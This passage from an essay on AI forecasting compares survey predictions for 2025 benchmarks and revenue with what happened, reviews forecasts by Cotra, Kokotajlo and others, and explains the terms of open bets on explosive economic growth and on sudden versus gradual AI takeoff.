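A survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, gives a fairer comparison because the organisers fixed the questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of the survey's 421 forecasters with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
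|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
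| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Although half of these forecasters expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, the group underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in the year, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

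People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted near-term benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still believe human-level AI is decades away, if they think benchmarks leave out most of what matters. A good record of predicting the next year's scores is therefore weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, and even weaker evidence about whether the takeoff will be sudden.

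Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in that survey, also made ten predictions for 2026, giving five tasks an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance. She scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. AI had already beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest IMO problem, both among the five easier tasks, but it was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. She used two AI models to help with the scoring and overruled one of them on whether AI could yet organise a child's birthday party.

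An older forecast of Cotra's, for when AI would transform the world, underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In a passage that a reader quoted beneath *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander says she got the growth in spending and computing power about right but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. At 200% a year, algorithms become 243 times as efficient in five years, compared with less than four times at 30%.

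Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted how AI would develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, praises the essay as almost entirely right. Two of the misses it lists happened sooner than he predicted, including AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. A third was a rise in AI propaganda, which didn't happen.

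The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds that three of the essay's main predictions are on track, four are undecided, and one, that open models would fade away, was wrong.

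| Forecast | Too slow about | Too fast about |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's older forecast | Better algorithms | |
| Metaculus, 2021 | IMO gold | |
| Christiano, 2022 | IMO gold | |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Cybersecurity, computer use, revenue | Software problems, public concern |
| *AI 2027*, from 2025 | Revenue | Software problems, company values, AI's help with research, public concern |
| Cotra, for 2026 | Mathematics, games | |
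| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Benchmarks | |

Most of these forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, and *AI 2027* is the main exception. Both groups that forecast revenue underestimated it and overestimated how much the public would care. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't belong in the table, because nobody can yet say which dates were best. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and then slightly earlier in 2026.

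Nearly all the errors in the table are about how fast AI improved. None of the forecasts gave a probability that some measure would leap far above its trend, so they can't show whether such leaps are more common than gradualists believe. Cotra wrote in August that nothing about 2026 had refuted her view that an intelligence explosion could begin that year.

### Bets that are still open

The largest recent bet is about economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the participants agreed to in August. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill bet $60,000 that the United States would see explosive growth by the end of 2033. Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll bet $240,000 that it would not.

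The fast-growth side wins if real output per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous high, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems in the population. The bet ends as soon as a qualifying quarter appears in the official figures. If none has appeared by early 2034, the other side wins.

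At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Its members' willingness to bet may mean they think the chance is much higher, because they would collect their winnings in a world that was already getting much richer, where the money might matter less to them. The stakes are not in escrow, so each side is trusting the other to pay.

At 15% a year, output per person doubles in about five years, close to the pace Christiano expects before growth becomes explosive. But the result may not show which kind of takeoff happened.

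| What happens | Who wins |
|---|---|
| A gradual takeoff brings 15% growth by the end of 2033 | Fast-growth side, before superintelligence |
| A sudden takeoff brings 15% growth by the end of 2033 | Fast-growth side, after the takeoff has begun |
| A sudden takeoff kills everyone by the end of 2033 | Nobody can collect |
| Growth stays below 15% until 2034, with or without a later takeoff | No-fast-growth side |

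A win for the fast-growth side would be strong evidence against a sudden takeoff only if AI was still well short of superintelligence at the time. If the other side won, the result would be equally consistent with a sudden takeoff in 2035 and with no takeoff at all.

Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would exist by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%. If Anthropic is right, the economy will have had little time to change first, which would favour a sudden takeoff. A miss would show only that the date was wrong. Redwood gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had also predicted what would happen along the way.

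In 2021, Yudkowsky guessed, very tentatively, that AGI would kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars. A reader proposed a bet that AGI would not have killed everyone a month after the first fully self-driving car went on sale or into service. The car would have to be able to drive itself from one coast of the United States to the other. The bet tests part of the sudden-takeoff view, because it depends on whether weaker AI will do an ordinary job before AGI kills everyone. But regulators could delay the cars for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, and Yudkowsky couldn't collect if he won because everyone would be dead.

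Christiano's own proposed bet comes closest to distinguishing a gradual takeoff from a sudden one. In a comment on the IMO bet, he gave a 25% chance that automation would make the world economy grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045. Yudkowsky would win once the end looked too close to leave time for four such years, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano would therefore win in a gradual takeoff and Yudkowsky in a sudden one, and either could win before superintelligence had finished transforming the world.

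Christiano would need four years of extraordinary growth to win the bet, and Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Christiano admitted that such a late payout was unsatisfying. He wondered whether a higher growth threshold would work better, but he thought growth was less likely to reach it, and he guessed that they would learn more from disagreements about more likely events.
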